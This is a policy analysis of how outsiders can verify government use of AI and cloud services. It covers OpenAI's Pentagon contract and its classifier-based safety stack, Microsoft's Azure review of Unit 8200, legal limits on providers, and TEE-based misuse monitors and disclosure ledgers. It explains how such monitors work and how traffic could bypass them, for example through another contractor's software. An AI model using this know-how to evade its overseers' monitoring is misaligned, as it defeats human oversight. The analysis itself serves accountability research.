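Google's terms for classified work remain mostly unknown. Its 2025 prototype contract included briefings for the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI, and seminars on responsible AI. The Intercept found no oversight section in the documents it received about Google or xAI, but it was still waiting for their classified-network contracts, so there may be one in papers the government hasn't released. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* assumes that the other companies accepted the same terms as OpenAI. Michael told CNBC that guardrails are negotiable with each company. Hundreds of Google employees urged their chief executive to refuse classified work, partly because the company might never learn of harmful uses.

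### Can OpenAI "independently verify" its limits?

OpenAI claims its deployment will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed", partly by running and updating classifiers. If so, it has solved much of the problem that Anthropic couldn't. Tillipman thinks the *safety stack*, OpenAI's name for the technical safeguards around its model, may be the most meaningful protection in the agreement, because it could block a request before it does harm. Amodei dismissed it as "safety theater" in an internal memo that a news site published, though he runs Anthropic, a competitor, and wrote the memo hours after it lost the Pentagon's business.

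To verify compliance with the red lines, OpenAI's cleared staff would first have to see the requests and answers, or at least the classifier's flags and the text behind them. Anthropic's experience shows that a monitor can run on a classified network without its developer ever seeing the results. OpenAI hasn't published anything that shows where its classifier's results go, though the redacted section on system oversight might explain it.

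OpenAI's engineers would also have to know that every request passes through the safety stack. A military unit may reach a model through another contractor's software, as happened with Claude in Palantir's Maven system, and that contractor's agreement might have different terms. The engineers would need network records from the provider to confirm that no other copy or route exists.

The volume of requests also makes review difficult. Suppose the military sends a million requests a day and cleared staff can read 500 of them. A random sample of that size has a 95 per cent chance of including a prohibited request only if at least about 6,000 of the million are prohibited. A classifier can select requests that are more likely to be prohibited, but it also makes mistakes.

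Even staff who saw every request would lack facts that determine whether it was lawful, such as whether the speaker is a US person. They would need access to warrants and case files, which the agency could withhold from anyone who doesn't need them for their work. Embedding engineers with the analysts might help, because the engineers would hear what a project is for. But they would also become colleagues of the people under review, and the released contract describes their job as helping the government install and use the system.

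Running a model only in the cloud limits one kind of misuse, because a weapon that has to work without a network connection can't depend on a model in a distant data centre. But a model can contribute a great deal to targeting without running on the weapon. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, Claude was proposing targets for the campaign in Iran from a classified network.

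If the staff found a violation, they would need the power to act. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract, as with any contract. Tillipman doubts that this would help much. The violation would already have happened, and officials had reportedly been ready to use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic tried to withdraw it. She also asks which term would prevail if the safety stack blocked something that "all lawful purposes" allowed, which the published text doesn't specify. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions", and hoped that good models would keep the government willing to work with the company even if the safety stack annoyed it.

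OpenAI may well be able to notice some violations. But to verify that none has occurred, as it claims it can, it would need to see all the traffic, know the legal context and be free to act, and it hasn't published evidence of any of these. The claim that it can do this "independently" also seems overstated, because its employees rely on the customer for their clearances and access to the building.

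The published documents show no current way for outsiders to confirm the claim. A congressional committee, the Pentagon's inspector general or a court could in principle examine a classified system, but none of the published clauses gives them access to OpenAI's classifier or its flags. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, finds that compliance with such guardrails is often hidden from Congress and the public. It adds that the Pentagon may lack the data to monitor AI systems because companies treat so much information about them as proprietary.

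A cleared inspector could test part of the claim fairly easily. The inspector could use an ordinary military account to send requests that clearly cross a red line, without warning OpenAI's staff, and count how many the staff report. If the inspector sent 60 such requests and the staff reported them all, the inspector could be 95 per cent confident that the staff miss fewer than about one in 20 requests of that kind. The result could be published without revealing any real operation, but the test would not cover requests that bypass the safety stack.

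## What Microsoft learned about military use of Azure without reading the data

Journalists reported that an Israeli military unit was storing intercepted calls on Azure, which Microsoft's terms prohibited. Microsoft investigated and shut off some of the unit's services without looking at the stored data. The investigation is the best-documented test so far of whether a provider can check what a government customer is doing without reading its data.

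### From "no evidence" to a suspension

On 15 May 2025, after press reports and employee protests, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review and of additional fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to harm people in Gaza, or that the Israel Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms of service. Fortune reported that Microsoft didn't name the firm or publish its report.

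The Guardian and two Israeli outlets published their investigation on 6 August. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, Unit 8200, which resembles the US National Security Agency, had moved recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls to a separate area within Azure. This let the unit keep almost everyone's calls, whereas its own servers had only had room for those of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects.

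Nine days later, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, before that review was finished, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Davies and Abraham (2025), in *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology*, called this the first known case of a US technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began. The military kept its other Microsoft services. Microsoft published its final account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, in June 2026, with the factual findings unchanged.

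### Whose evidence supports which claim

Microsoft's findings are much narrower than the journalists' report. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to employees, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the review had found support for "elements" of The Guardian's reporting. He cited evidence about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The rest of the reporting comes from leaked documents and people who spoke to journalists.

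| Claim | Evidence for it | Microsoft's position |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry stored data in the Netherlands and used AI services | Microsoft's business records | Confirmed |
| The Dutch servers held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025 | Leaked Microsoft documents | No published figure |
| The data included millions of intercepted calls | Microsoft and Israeli intelligence sources, with leaked documents | It didn't know of any such use before the report, and never examined the content |
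| The calls helped the military plan airstrikes | Three Israeli intelligence sources | It found no evidence of harm in May 2025, and the final summary doesn't return to the question |
| The unit moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the report | The Guardian's sources | The customer chose to transfer its data in August |
| The unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud | Israeli intelligence sources | The final summary only cites press reports of a move to a competitor |

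The military's own account was little help, since after the report appeared it denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data. The Guardian's *Microsoft investigates Israeli military's use of Azure cloud storage* (2025) reports that the denial surprised Microsoft's leaders, because the company's storage contracts with the defence ministry were not secret.

### What the bills could show

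Covington and Microsoft worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Billing records can show that a military customer is quickly increasing its storage in one region and has started buying machine translation.

The leaked figures suggest that such records can reveal a lot. *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, from the digital rights group Access Now and four other organisations, cites documents in which the military's monthly use of Azure's AI tools rose 64-fold between September 2023 and March 2024. Translation and a language model made up almost three-quarters of the usage, and speech services made up the rest. An agency that buys a lot of storage, speech recognition and translation is probably processing recordings of people talking.

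But a permitted job would produce the same pattern. The ministry with the helpline would also buy storage and speech recognition, and might need translation for callers who speak other languages. The bill wouldn't show who was on the recordings or whether an agency had grounds to suspect them.

Storage volume doesn't show how much audio there is. +972 Magazine equates the 11,500 terabytes with about 200 million hours, which implies 128 kilobits a second, a typical rate for music. At 16 kilobits a second, which is enough for speech, the same space would hold 1.6 billion hours. There would be far fewer hours of audio if much of the data was video. The August report also couldn't determine how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200 rather than to other parts of the military. The Guardian later put the calls alone at up to 8,000 terabytes, as quoted in Law in Action's *Big Tech and Military*.

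The emails and messages probably showed the purpose more clearly, because people discuss what a project is for. One leaked document described daily contact between Microsoft's engineers and the unit. According to an intelligence source who spoke to +972 Magazine, the unit told executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary that it was running out of server space and that the files were audio. The executives weren't supposed to know exactly what the files were, but the source thought it was "pretty clear". Microsoft hasn't published what its investigators found in the correspondence.

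### Why the first review missed it

The first review was much broader, covering harm in Gaza and compliance in general. By the second, in August, the investigators had a specific allegation to test, which pointed them to one unit, one kind of data and storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft described the new allegations as "additional and precise". Neither review examined the customer's data, so lack of access to it can't explain why only the second found a problem.

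The Guardian reported that the first review also relied partly on assurances from staff in Israel, and that executives at headquarters later couldn't verify some of what those staff had told them. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists, and some executives wondered whether they were more loyal to the military than to Microsoft. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, concludes that "those who knew most told the least", and that this is partly why the review cleared Microsoft.

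These anonymous accounts describe what executives suspected and don't prove that any employee lied. Staff with Israeli security clearances may also have had legal reasons to say little. But Microsoft evidently lost confidence in its local managers. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that the head of Microsoft Israel and several managers from its governance division left in May 2026 after an investigation by headquarters. Microsoft France temporarily took over the subsidiary. The final summary doesn't mention any of this.

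Headquarters shares the blame with the local staff. According to the leaked files, senior executives knew from 2021 that Unit 8200 planned to move large amounts of sensitive and classified intelligence to Azure. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended a meeting with the unit's commander that year, though the company says he stayed for ten minutes and denies that its leaders supported a surveillance project. Headquarters may have known that the data was intelligence without knowing that it was phone calls, but it could have asked what a signals intelligence agency wanted to store. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft should avoid contributing to rights abuses* (2025) argues that years of reporting on the occupation had given the company ample reason to look more closely.

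Microsoft acknowledged in its May statement that it can't see the ministry's government cloud, which other providers supply, or how customers use Microsoft software on their own servers. Its finding of "no evidence" therefore didn't cover those systems, though a reader who saw only the headline could easily have missed that.

### The data left before the services stopped

Microsoft disabled the services 50 days after The Guardian's report, and by then the recordings were apparently gone. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025), a complaint to Ireland's data protection regulator alleges that the transfer of the recordings began the day after the report. The complaint cites whistleblowers' screenshots as evidence that Microsoft greatly increased the limits on how much data the military could move at once.

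The limits could have affected how much data was still on Azure when Microsoft suspended the services. Moving 8,000 terabytes in a week takes a sustained rate of about 106 gigabits a second. At 10 gigabits a second, the move would take 74 days, so about a third of the recordings would still have been there at the suspension. The screenshots don't show whether Microsoft's managers understood what they were helping to move, and an increase in a large customer's limit could be routine.

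According to Al-Monitor's *Microsoft faces complaint EU over Israeli surveillance data* (2025), Microsoft replied that customers own their data, that this customer chose to transfer it, and that the transfer didn't impede the investigation. The last point is plausible only because the investigators had already decided not to examine the data. The transfer could have deprived any later inspector, or a court that wanted to know what the files were, of the most important evidence.

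The unit could also continue its work with another provider. Davies and Abraham reported that it planned to use Amazon Web Services, though neither Amazon nor the military responded to their questions. Amazon and Google hold the contract for Nimbus, Israel's government cloud programme, and agreed to build data centres in Israel to keep government data beyond the reach of foreign regulators. In 2022, Israel's Justice Ministry warned that foreign courts might order a cloud company to restrict its services or hand over data. A provider that enforces its terms may therefore push such a customer towards a cloud service that outsiders can observe even less.

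### Microsoft's privacy argument and its critics

In his message, Smith gave two principles for the review: Microsoft doesn't provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and it doesn't access customers' content in this kind of investigation. He admitted that the second made the first harder to enforce, since Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from accessing information that The Guardian's sources had.

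The privacy argument is strong. Hospitals and courts also use Azure, and they would have reason to leave if Microsoft opened a customer's files whenever a newspaper made an allegation. In this case, its investigators would also have listened to the private calls of people the unit had already recorded without their consent.

But the argument supports limiting what Microsoft reads, and the critics mostly asked for other things. EFF, a US digital rights group, called the suspension a positive step and asked for the full findings, including which units and services the review had covered. It also questioned whether the second review could be thorough when, by its account, the same law firm had carried out the first. In a letter written before the final summary, Access Now asked which services were still active and how Microsoft would compensate Palestinians its services had helped to harm. It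 also urged Microsoft to end any business with the Israeli military that contributes to grave abuses.

The final summary explains the method and sets out reforms, but it doesn't list the disabled services or include Covington's report. Microsoft could probably have published more from its own business records without revealing anyone's calls, though its contracts may limit what it can disclose about a customer.

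The company also acted without proof of what the files contained. It decided to disable the services based on business records, told the ministry, and gave it a chance to show that it had complied with the terms. This is a sensible standard for a contract, because a customer that won't explain a suspicious pattern can lose a service without anyone opening its files.

### Which mechanism would have changed the outcome?

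Attestation would almost certainly not have helped, because the unit was reportedly using ordinary storage and AI services. Compute accounting would not have helped either, since Microsoft already knew how much the customer was using.

Inspecting a few files would have been far more informative. If half of the stored files were intercepted calls, a random sample of five would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one. Sampling works much better in this case than when a ministry hides a few intercepted calls among millions of permitted ones. An inspector would still have needed Unit 8200's legal files to learn whether it had grounds to suspect the speakers. The unit would probably have refused such an inspection, but a contract could have allowed Microsoft to suspend the service if it did.

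If Microsoft had temporarily limited large data exports on 6 August, it might have preserved the evidence for an inspection. But it would also have been withholding a military's own data during a war, which it may have had no contractual right to do.

Microsoft probably had its best chance to intervene in 2021, before the engineers built the separate area. It could have required the unit to declare in writing what kinds of data it would store and under what legal authority. Every few months, a team outside Israel could then have compared the declaration with the storage and AI billing records that Microsoft already kept. If the unit had declared "cybersecurity records", the purchases of translation and speech recognition would have looked odd, and an engineer who heard about the audio files would have known that the declaration was false. This might have exposed the project years earlier.

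Earlier discovery wouldn't necessarily have ended the surveillance. One source told +972 Magazine that using Azure cost considerably more than buying servers would have. Others said the collection was too large for the military's own servers, so Microsoft might at least have delayed or shrunk the project by refusing the contract.

### The five follow-up measures

The final summary commits Microsoft to five changes:

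1. Improve the review of national security work before signing a contract.
2. Re-examine how the company oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
3. Periodically review its acceptable-use and national security policies as projects and political conditions change.
4. Give employees more guidance on applying those policies and on when to raise a question with someone more senior.
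5. Add ways for employees to report concerns, including an anonymous channel called "Trusted Technology Review".

These measures concern contracts, staff and policy, and none adds technical verification. Microsoft hasn't promised automatic alerts for suspicious usage, a right to inspect samples or a log that outsiders can check. The third measure includes reconsidering what should trigger a closer look at a customer. A sudden rise in storage could be one trigger, but the summary doesn't specify any.

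The change to clearances addresses the failure of the first review most directly. But Microsoft also promises to obey each country's clearance laws, so the change can't help if those laws forbid engineers from telling headquarters what a project is for. The anonymous channel may be more useful, since people with inside knowledge exposed the project by talking to journalists. Employees would have to trust it, though, and Access Now's letter alleges that Microsoft often retaliated against staff who raised earlier warnings.

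## When oversight turns a provider into a surveillance intermediary

Microsoft could have played a few of Unit 8200's files to find out whether they were intercepted calls, but it chose not to. A company that listens to a government's recordings to stop surveillance is itself listening to people who never agreed to it. Microsoft avoided this problem, but stricter checks would raise it. If a law compels a company to listen, the company may also end up working for the state it was supposed to check.

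### Two opposite meanings

The term *surveillance intermediary* first referred to companies that help to constrain surveillance. Rozenshtein's 2018 law article *Surveillance Intermediaries* describes them as "large, powerful companies that stand between the government and our data." His main example is Apple. After a 2015 mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, a court ordered Apple to disable some security features on an attacker's iPhone. Apple didn't dispute that it could do this, but it fought the order for months and never helped to unlock the phone.

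*Surveillance Intermediaries* describes three ways such companies resist. They can refuse informal cooperation and go to court, design products that are harder to search, or campaign to turn legislators and the public against a programme. The companies also draw in courts, Congress, and trade and foreign relations agencies, which might otherwise have left the matter to the police and intelligence services.

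Companies still give governments a lot of data. *Developments in the Law* (2018), a survey in the Harvard Law Review, reports that Google received 16,823 government requests in six months and supplied at least some information for about 80 per cent. Many of those requests were presumably lawful and narrow, so the figure doesn't show that Google gave in too easily.

The older, opposite worry, as Rozenshtein summarises it, is that a government can control a few large companies more easily than millions of users, and that the companies may cooperate to obey the law, please regulators or sell data. AT&T and Verizon helped the US government with warrantless surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly through "handshake agreements". A legal duty to watch customers would go further, because companies would have to collect information they otherwise wouldn't have.

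A provider that checked the ministry would be resisting surveillance by carrying out some of its own. A program that picks intercepted calls out of a helpline's recordings could, with small changes, pick out callers who criticise the government. Whether it protects those callers depends largely on who controls the program and who receives its flags.

### Three harms and how each could happen

One danger is that the provider learns state secrets or private facts about citizens. A classifier that wrongly flagged 850,000 of the ministry's calls, as in the earlier example, would pick out about 142,000 hours of people discussing debts, illnesses and divorces. If the provider's reviewers listened to 1 per cent of those hours, they would hear about 1,400 hours, and a reviewer might recognise a neighbour. If the customer were an intelligence agency, the phone numbers attached to the recordings would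 identify its targets without anyone listening. A provider with its headquarters abroad might then receive an order from its own government to hand over the list of targets.

Monitoring could also spread from government customers to everyone else. A provider might build a transcript classifier to satisfy one defence contract, then run it for all customers because maintaining two versions costs more. The classifier would then process a hospital's dictated notes and a newspaper's interviews. A few years later, a legislature that knows the classifier exists might order providers to use it to look for benefit fraud. This example is hypothetical, but each step would cost little and be easy to defend at the time, and none would require bad intentions.

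Finally, somebody could demand or steal the records. Suppose an official discovers the ministry's intercepted calls and copies a few from home as evidence. The ministry's investigators could ask for the network records that the provider keeps to help an auditor expose the ministry's abuses, and identify the whistleblower from the connection to the official's address.

*Internet Technology Companies as Evidence Intermediaries*, another law article, notes that police often make such demands of technology companies, seeking evidence about the identities, communications and conduct of suspects and victims. US law also gives records held by a company less protection than papers at home. *Using the Current FISA Reauthorization Debate to Close the Data Broker Loophole* (2026) traces this to the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court established in 1979. Under the doctrine, people who share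 information with a company can no longer reasonably expect it to stay private, so the government may obtain it without a warrant. The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which generally requires a warrant for a phone's location history, but many business records remain easier to get.

Theft is also a realistic danger. In 2024, hackers whom US agencies linked to China broke into American phone companies, took customers' call records and copied some of the information the companies had gathered for law enforcement under court orders. A store of oversight records about government agencies would be at least as tempting to hackers. Deleting the records sooner would reduce this risk, but it would also help a ministry whose misconduct comes to light only after two years.

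### Securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers

Heim and colleagues offer the most developed proposal for using providers in this way, and they give providers four roles. They compare the arrangement to existing rules for banks and for airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and sometimes refuse boarding.

| Role | What the provider would do | What that would mean for the ministry |
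|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models, data and buildings from attack | Guard the 125 servers and patch their firmware |
| Record keeper | Keep high-level records of who used how much computing power | Retain the ministry's account details and its 720,000 chip-hours |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and whether their work matches what they declared | Check that the chips' activity is consistent with running a finished model |
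| Enforcer | Slow, limit or cut off customers who break the rules | Suspend the ministry's account or one of its jobs |

The provider would use billing records, technical readings such as power use and network traffic, and customer information, including names, payment details, network addresses and sometimes identity documents. It would not read the customer's code or data, because Heim and colleagues consider direct access unacceptable.

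Proponents' main answer to the privacy objection is that the scheme would cover very few customers, because it concerns only companies that train or run the most powerful AI models. Data protection law also restricts the use of information about companies much less than the use of information about individuals. The provider could give the government only aggregated figures, and keep detailed records to itself unless it found a violation or received a legal demand. It could also check less risky work occasionally instead of monitoring it continuously.

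These answers are fairly convincing for AI companies but don't work well for the ministry. Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 NVIDIA H100 chips for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which a US rule of the time required a report. That is 180 times the ministry's chip-hours. A threshold low enough to include the ministry would also include a great many universities and ordinary businesses, which is another way for monitoring to spread. The ministry, like a company, is not a natural person, but its recordings contain many people's voices. A promise to disclose records only in response to a legal demand is only limited reassurance when the customer belongs to the government that can make the demand.

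Heim and colleagues recognise that reporting duties must be weighed against "potential for misuse or government overreach". They also want to keep verification separate from enforcement, so that a provider could report a problem without cutting anyone off, and a regulator could act on evidence from elsewhere. That separation seems even more useful when the customer is a government, because the provider could keep the records while another body decided what they meant.

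Under the proposal, cloud providers would report in a standard form so that their reports could be combined to catch customers who split their work among several companies. The combined file might reveal that the ministry had moved its intercepted calls to another cloud, but it would also be a much better target for thieves and investigators than any one company's records.

### Customer-identification rules since 2024

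US officials have pursued the record-keeping role further than the others, mostly to keep foreign rivals away from American chips. In 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies, and in 2023 President Biden added reports about foreigners who train large AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* describes the proposed rule that followed in January 2024. "KYC" is short for "know your customer", the banking term for such checks. The rule would have covered servers dedicated to a single client as well as shared ones.

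The Commerce Department's proposed rule would also have required cloud providers to verify all their foreign customers, however little computing they used. Critics objected that this would harm privacy and make US companies less competitive. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and two months later the proposal was still not in force, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

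The government has since turned to export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export (Legal 500, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A rule in the Federal Register (2026) changed this for some chips sold to China. From January, a licence to export them required the buyer to check its own customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote use.

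The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 that month to give BIS explicit power over remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, when BIS issued a broader rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule took effect on 19 November. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has legal authority for the whole rule, since the bureau had lobbied for the pending bill.

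Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know their chips are going to a foreign data centre that will provide computing power of more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit, and the ministry's 1,000 chips would exceed it if they were H100s. The Biden administration's abandoned rule on chip exports had allowed companies to ship more than twice as much without a licence.

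Suppliers must now find out who a data centre's customers are. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that BIS expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's own checks, including who directly or indirectly owns each customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a licence may also be necessary if a permitted customer uses the chips to train or supply models for a restricted one. The data centre may therefore have to ask who its customers' own customers are.

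The rule also exempts data centres that provide restricted companies with computing power only for systems that recommend products or content. WilmerHale notes that these systems must do nothing else, so somebody has to verify that. A rule about who the customer is has therefore started to require knowledge of what the customer does, though it doesn't affect which calls an allied ministry transcribes. The rule applies to data centres around the world, so operators outside the United States may have to make these checks whatever their own governments require.

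### What a provider may read and pass on

Even a provider that wanted to report the ministry would face legal limits. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that serve the public from disclosing the contents of communications they store for customers. There are exceptions if the customer consents, if the company needs to protect its own rights or property, or if someone faces death or serious injury. The Act restricts disclosure more than reading, so a provider's right to look at files on its own servers depends mostly on its contract with the customer.

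The Act treats account and usage records differently from content. A provider may give these records to a private auditor, but needs consent, a legal order or another exception before it gives them to a US government body, which could include an inspector general. The simplest solution is for the ministry to consent in the original contract. But a broad right of inspection in that contract might weaken the callers' protection, because some of the Act's protection for stored content applies only if the provider has no authority to access it for purposes beyond storage and processing. A data centre built for a single agency may fall outside these rules because it doesn't serve the public.

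Under EU data protection law, the ministry is the *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the provider is the *processor*, which acts on the controller's documented instructions. If the provider thinks an instruction breaks data protection law, it must immediately tell the ministry, which gave the instruction. The law also entitles the ministry to audit the provider but gives the provider no matching right. If the provider opened recordings for its own reasons, it would probably become a controller for that work and need its own legal basis. National security work falls outside the GDPR, so an intelligence agency's provider might not have even these duties.

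Classification adds another barrier. In the United States, people may see classified information only if they have a clearance, have signed a non-disclosure agreement and need the information for their work. A cleared engineer therefore can't simply alert the company's lawyers. However, a 1998 whistleblower law lets employees of intelligence contractors report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and then, by a set procedure, to the congressional intelligence committees. A provider could make sure its cleared staff know about this route before they start.

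The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government but not by private companies. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel and found white powder. The Supreme Court held that federal agents could look again at what the employees had already seen. But a company's search may count as a government search if the government prompted it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches, including tests that federal regulations allowed but didn't require, because the government had strongly encouraged them and wanted to share the results.

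By that reasoning, Microsoft acts privately when it enforces its own terms of service, but a law that ordered every provider to scan customers' recordings would probably turn the scans into government searches. Congress avoided this problem with images of child abuse by requiring companies to report the images they find but not to look for them. Courts have often relied on that difference when they treated the companies' scans as private. A similar law on surveillance could require providers to report clear evidence of it but not to search for it. That would protect callers better than compulsory scanning, but it would give providers another reason not to look.

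### Should a company judge the state?

Suppose the provider lawfully learns of the intercepted calls and decides the interception violates its policy. The ministry could reply that voters chose the government and nobody elected the company. Rozenshtein (2026) makes this argument about weapons in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*. He argues that a company that sold the military a fighter jet shouldn't decide which missions it may fly, and he thinks the same applies to limits that a company builds into an AI system. In an earlier article, he also warned that companies weaken democratic control when they change their products in ways that block lawful surveillance.

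Companies can answer that declining to take part is different from making policy. Rozenshtein accepts this. He writes that Anthropic may keep its restrictions and the Pentagon may find another supplier, and that "Neither side gets to conscript the other." He asks readers who sympathise with Anthropic to imagine a future president who wants to drop a company that refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement.

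The strength of the company's answer depends on how it refuses. A provider that states its limits before signing leaves the ministry free to go elsewhere. One that secretly studies each job and cuts off those it dislikes is acting more like a regulator, without a regulator's duty to give reasons or hear an appeal. When the ministry can get chips from many companies, one can refuse as a matter of conscience, but a sole supplier's refusal is close to a veto. The supplier may also suffer for refusing, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk.

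Rozenshtein also points out that a company's refusal can't constrain a government that can buy from someone else. He wants Congress to decide which AI systems the military may buy, what companies must or must not build into them, and what the public should learn about their use. Those limits would survive a change of supplier or president. A legislature could likewise set the rule for the ministry and require the provider to keep the records needed to check whether the ministry follows it. The provider could still withdraw, but it would no longer have to decide what counts as unlawful surveillance. This approach offers little where the legislature supports the surveillance or is afraid to oppose it, and a company's refusal may then be one of the few obstacles left.

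### Who should receive the evidence

If the provider doesn't judge its findings itself, it needs someone to send them to. No recipient is always both independent of the ministry and equipped to read secret technical evidence.

| Recipient | What it can do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Examine an agency's files and staff from inside, including secret work | The government can remove or obstruct the inspector |
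| Court | Order disclosure and give a binding ruling on the law | It needs a case, and people under secret surveillance rarely know enough to bring one |
| Legislative committee | Question officials, change the law and cut budgets | The ministry's own party may control it, and members may leak or lack technical staff |
| Independent auditor | Examine hashes, logs and source code in detail | It has only the access that a law or contract provides, and may depend on whoever pays it |

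An inspector general is the easiest recipient to arrange, because the office already exists and its staff can have clearances. But US inspectors general belong to the executive branch, and President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. The defence secretary can also stop some of the Pentagon inspector general's audits on national security grounds, although Congress has to be told.

Courts are harder for a government to ignore. But in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it couldn't show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. A provider's records might supply that proof, but only if the people affected could see them.

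Who can receive the provider's report also depends on the legal basis for the surveillance. The Century Foundation, a US research institute, explains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) covers interception of Americans' communications inside the United States for national security. A special court oversees these programmes, and the intelligence committees in Congress regularly review them. Interception abroad mostly comes under a presidential order from 1981, and neither the court nor the committees do much to check it. If the ministry's recordings came from a foreign cable, there might be no judge responsible for reading the provider's report.

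An independent auditor is probably the best first reader of the logs, because someone has to interpret them before a judge or legislator can use them. A statute should fix the auditor's access and fee so that the ministry can't cut either after an unwelcome finding. The auditor could then send serious findings simultaneously to the inspector general and a legislative committee that includes opposition members, which would make it harder for either to suppress them. A court could decide whether the transcription was lawful and, if not, order the ministry to stop. The provider would keep its records, answer the auditor's questions and carry out the court's order, without its employees having to listen to the calls.

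## Reporting violations without exposing the workload

A program could check whether the ministry broke the rules and report to an auditor without anyone listening to the ministry's calls. This *monitor* would run beside the ministry's workload inside the same trusted execution environment (TEE) and send out only a short result, perhaps a yes or a no. Attestation would let the auditor confirm that the approved monitor was running, and the TEE's encryption would stop the provider from reading the calls. AI developers already offer somewhat similar monitors, but customers mostly have to trust the developer's description of how the monitors behave.

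### Monitors that leave the data with the customer

Anthropic at first required customers who used its strongest models to let it keep their data for 30 days, so that it could detect misuse spread across many requests. Many customers in regulated industries such as banking found this hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, which entered public beta on 23 November 2026. Customers can now store their prompts and the model's responses in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys, and automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse.

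Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software in occasional 15-minute scans. If the software finds a suspicious pattern, the customer receives an alert. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the alert gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't open the transcripts, so the customer's security staff read them and report back.

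OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is similar. The company's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises that OpenAI will see only the category and severity of an alert, which it may use to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer gets the full alert and can show OpenAI the content in an appeal.

These systems let a supplier learn of possible misuse without reading anything, but they would do little against misuse by the ministry. Anthropic's system looks for cyberattacks, work on biological weapons and stolen passwords, none of which resembles transcribing the wrong phone calls. The people who read the flagged transcripts work for the customer, so officials would be investigating their own ministry. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that on Anthropic's own platform the monitor doesn't automatically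 cover uploaded files or the results of batch jobs, and a ministry with a large archive would probably work in batches.

Neither company's announcement mentions attestation of the monitor. OpenAI is separately testing Private Inference, which uses confidential computing to hide prompts from the company even while its model processes them. If a service hides prompts this way, its monitor also has to run inside the TEE to read them.

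### Recording every disclosure before it happens

A monitor inside a TEE still has to send some information out, and the customer will want to know what it sends. In November 2026, Shiina and colleagues presented CORDE, a system that releases information derived from a user's data only after recording its exact contents, its recipient and the stated reason in a ledger.

CORDE has two services in separate TEEs. The inference service runs the AI model and the program that controls it, and the ledger service keeps the record. Before sending a prompt, the user's software checks an attestation of the inference service, which covers the virtual machine, the programs in it and their start-up commands. It also checks which ledger the inference service uses, by the ledger's measurement and public key. Without this second check, a provider could run two genuine ledgers, record disclosures in one and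 show users the other.

Suppose the provider wants a report on why something failed:

1. A program inside the TEE writes the report. The software labels everything it derives from a user's data, so the report carries that user's label.
2. The inference service sends the ledger the exact text, the recipient and the reason.
3. The ledger gives the entry the next number in that user's sequence, stores it and confirms that it has done so.
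4. The inference service sends the text to the provider. If no confirmation arrives, it sends nothing.

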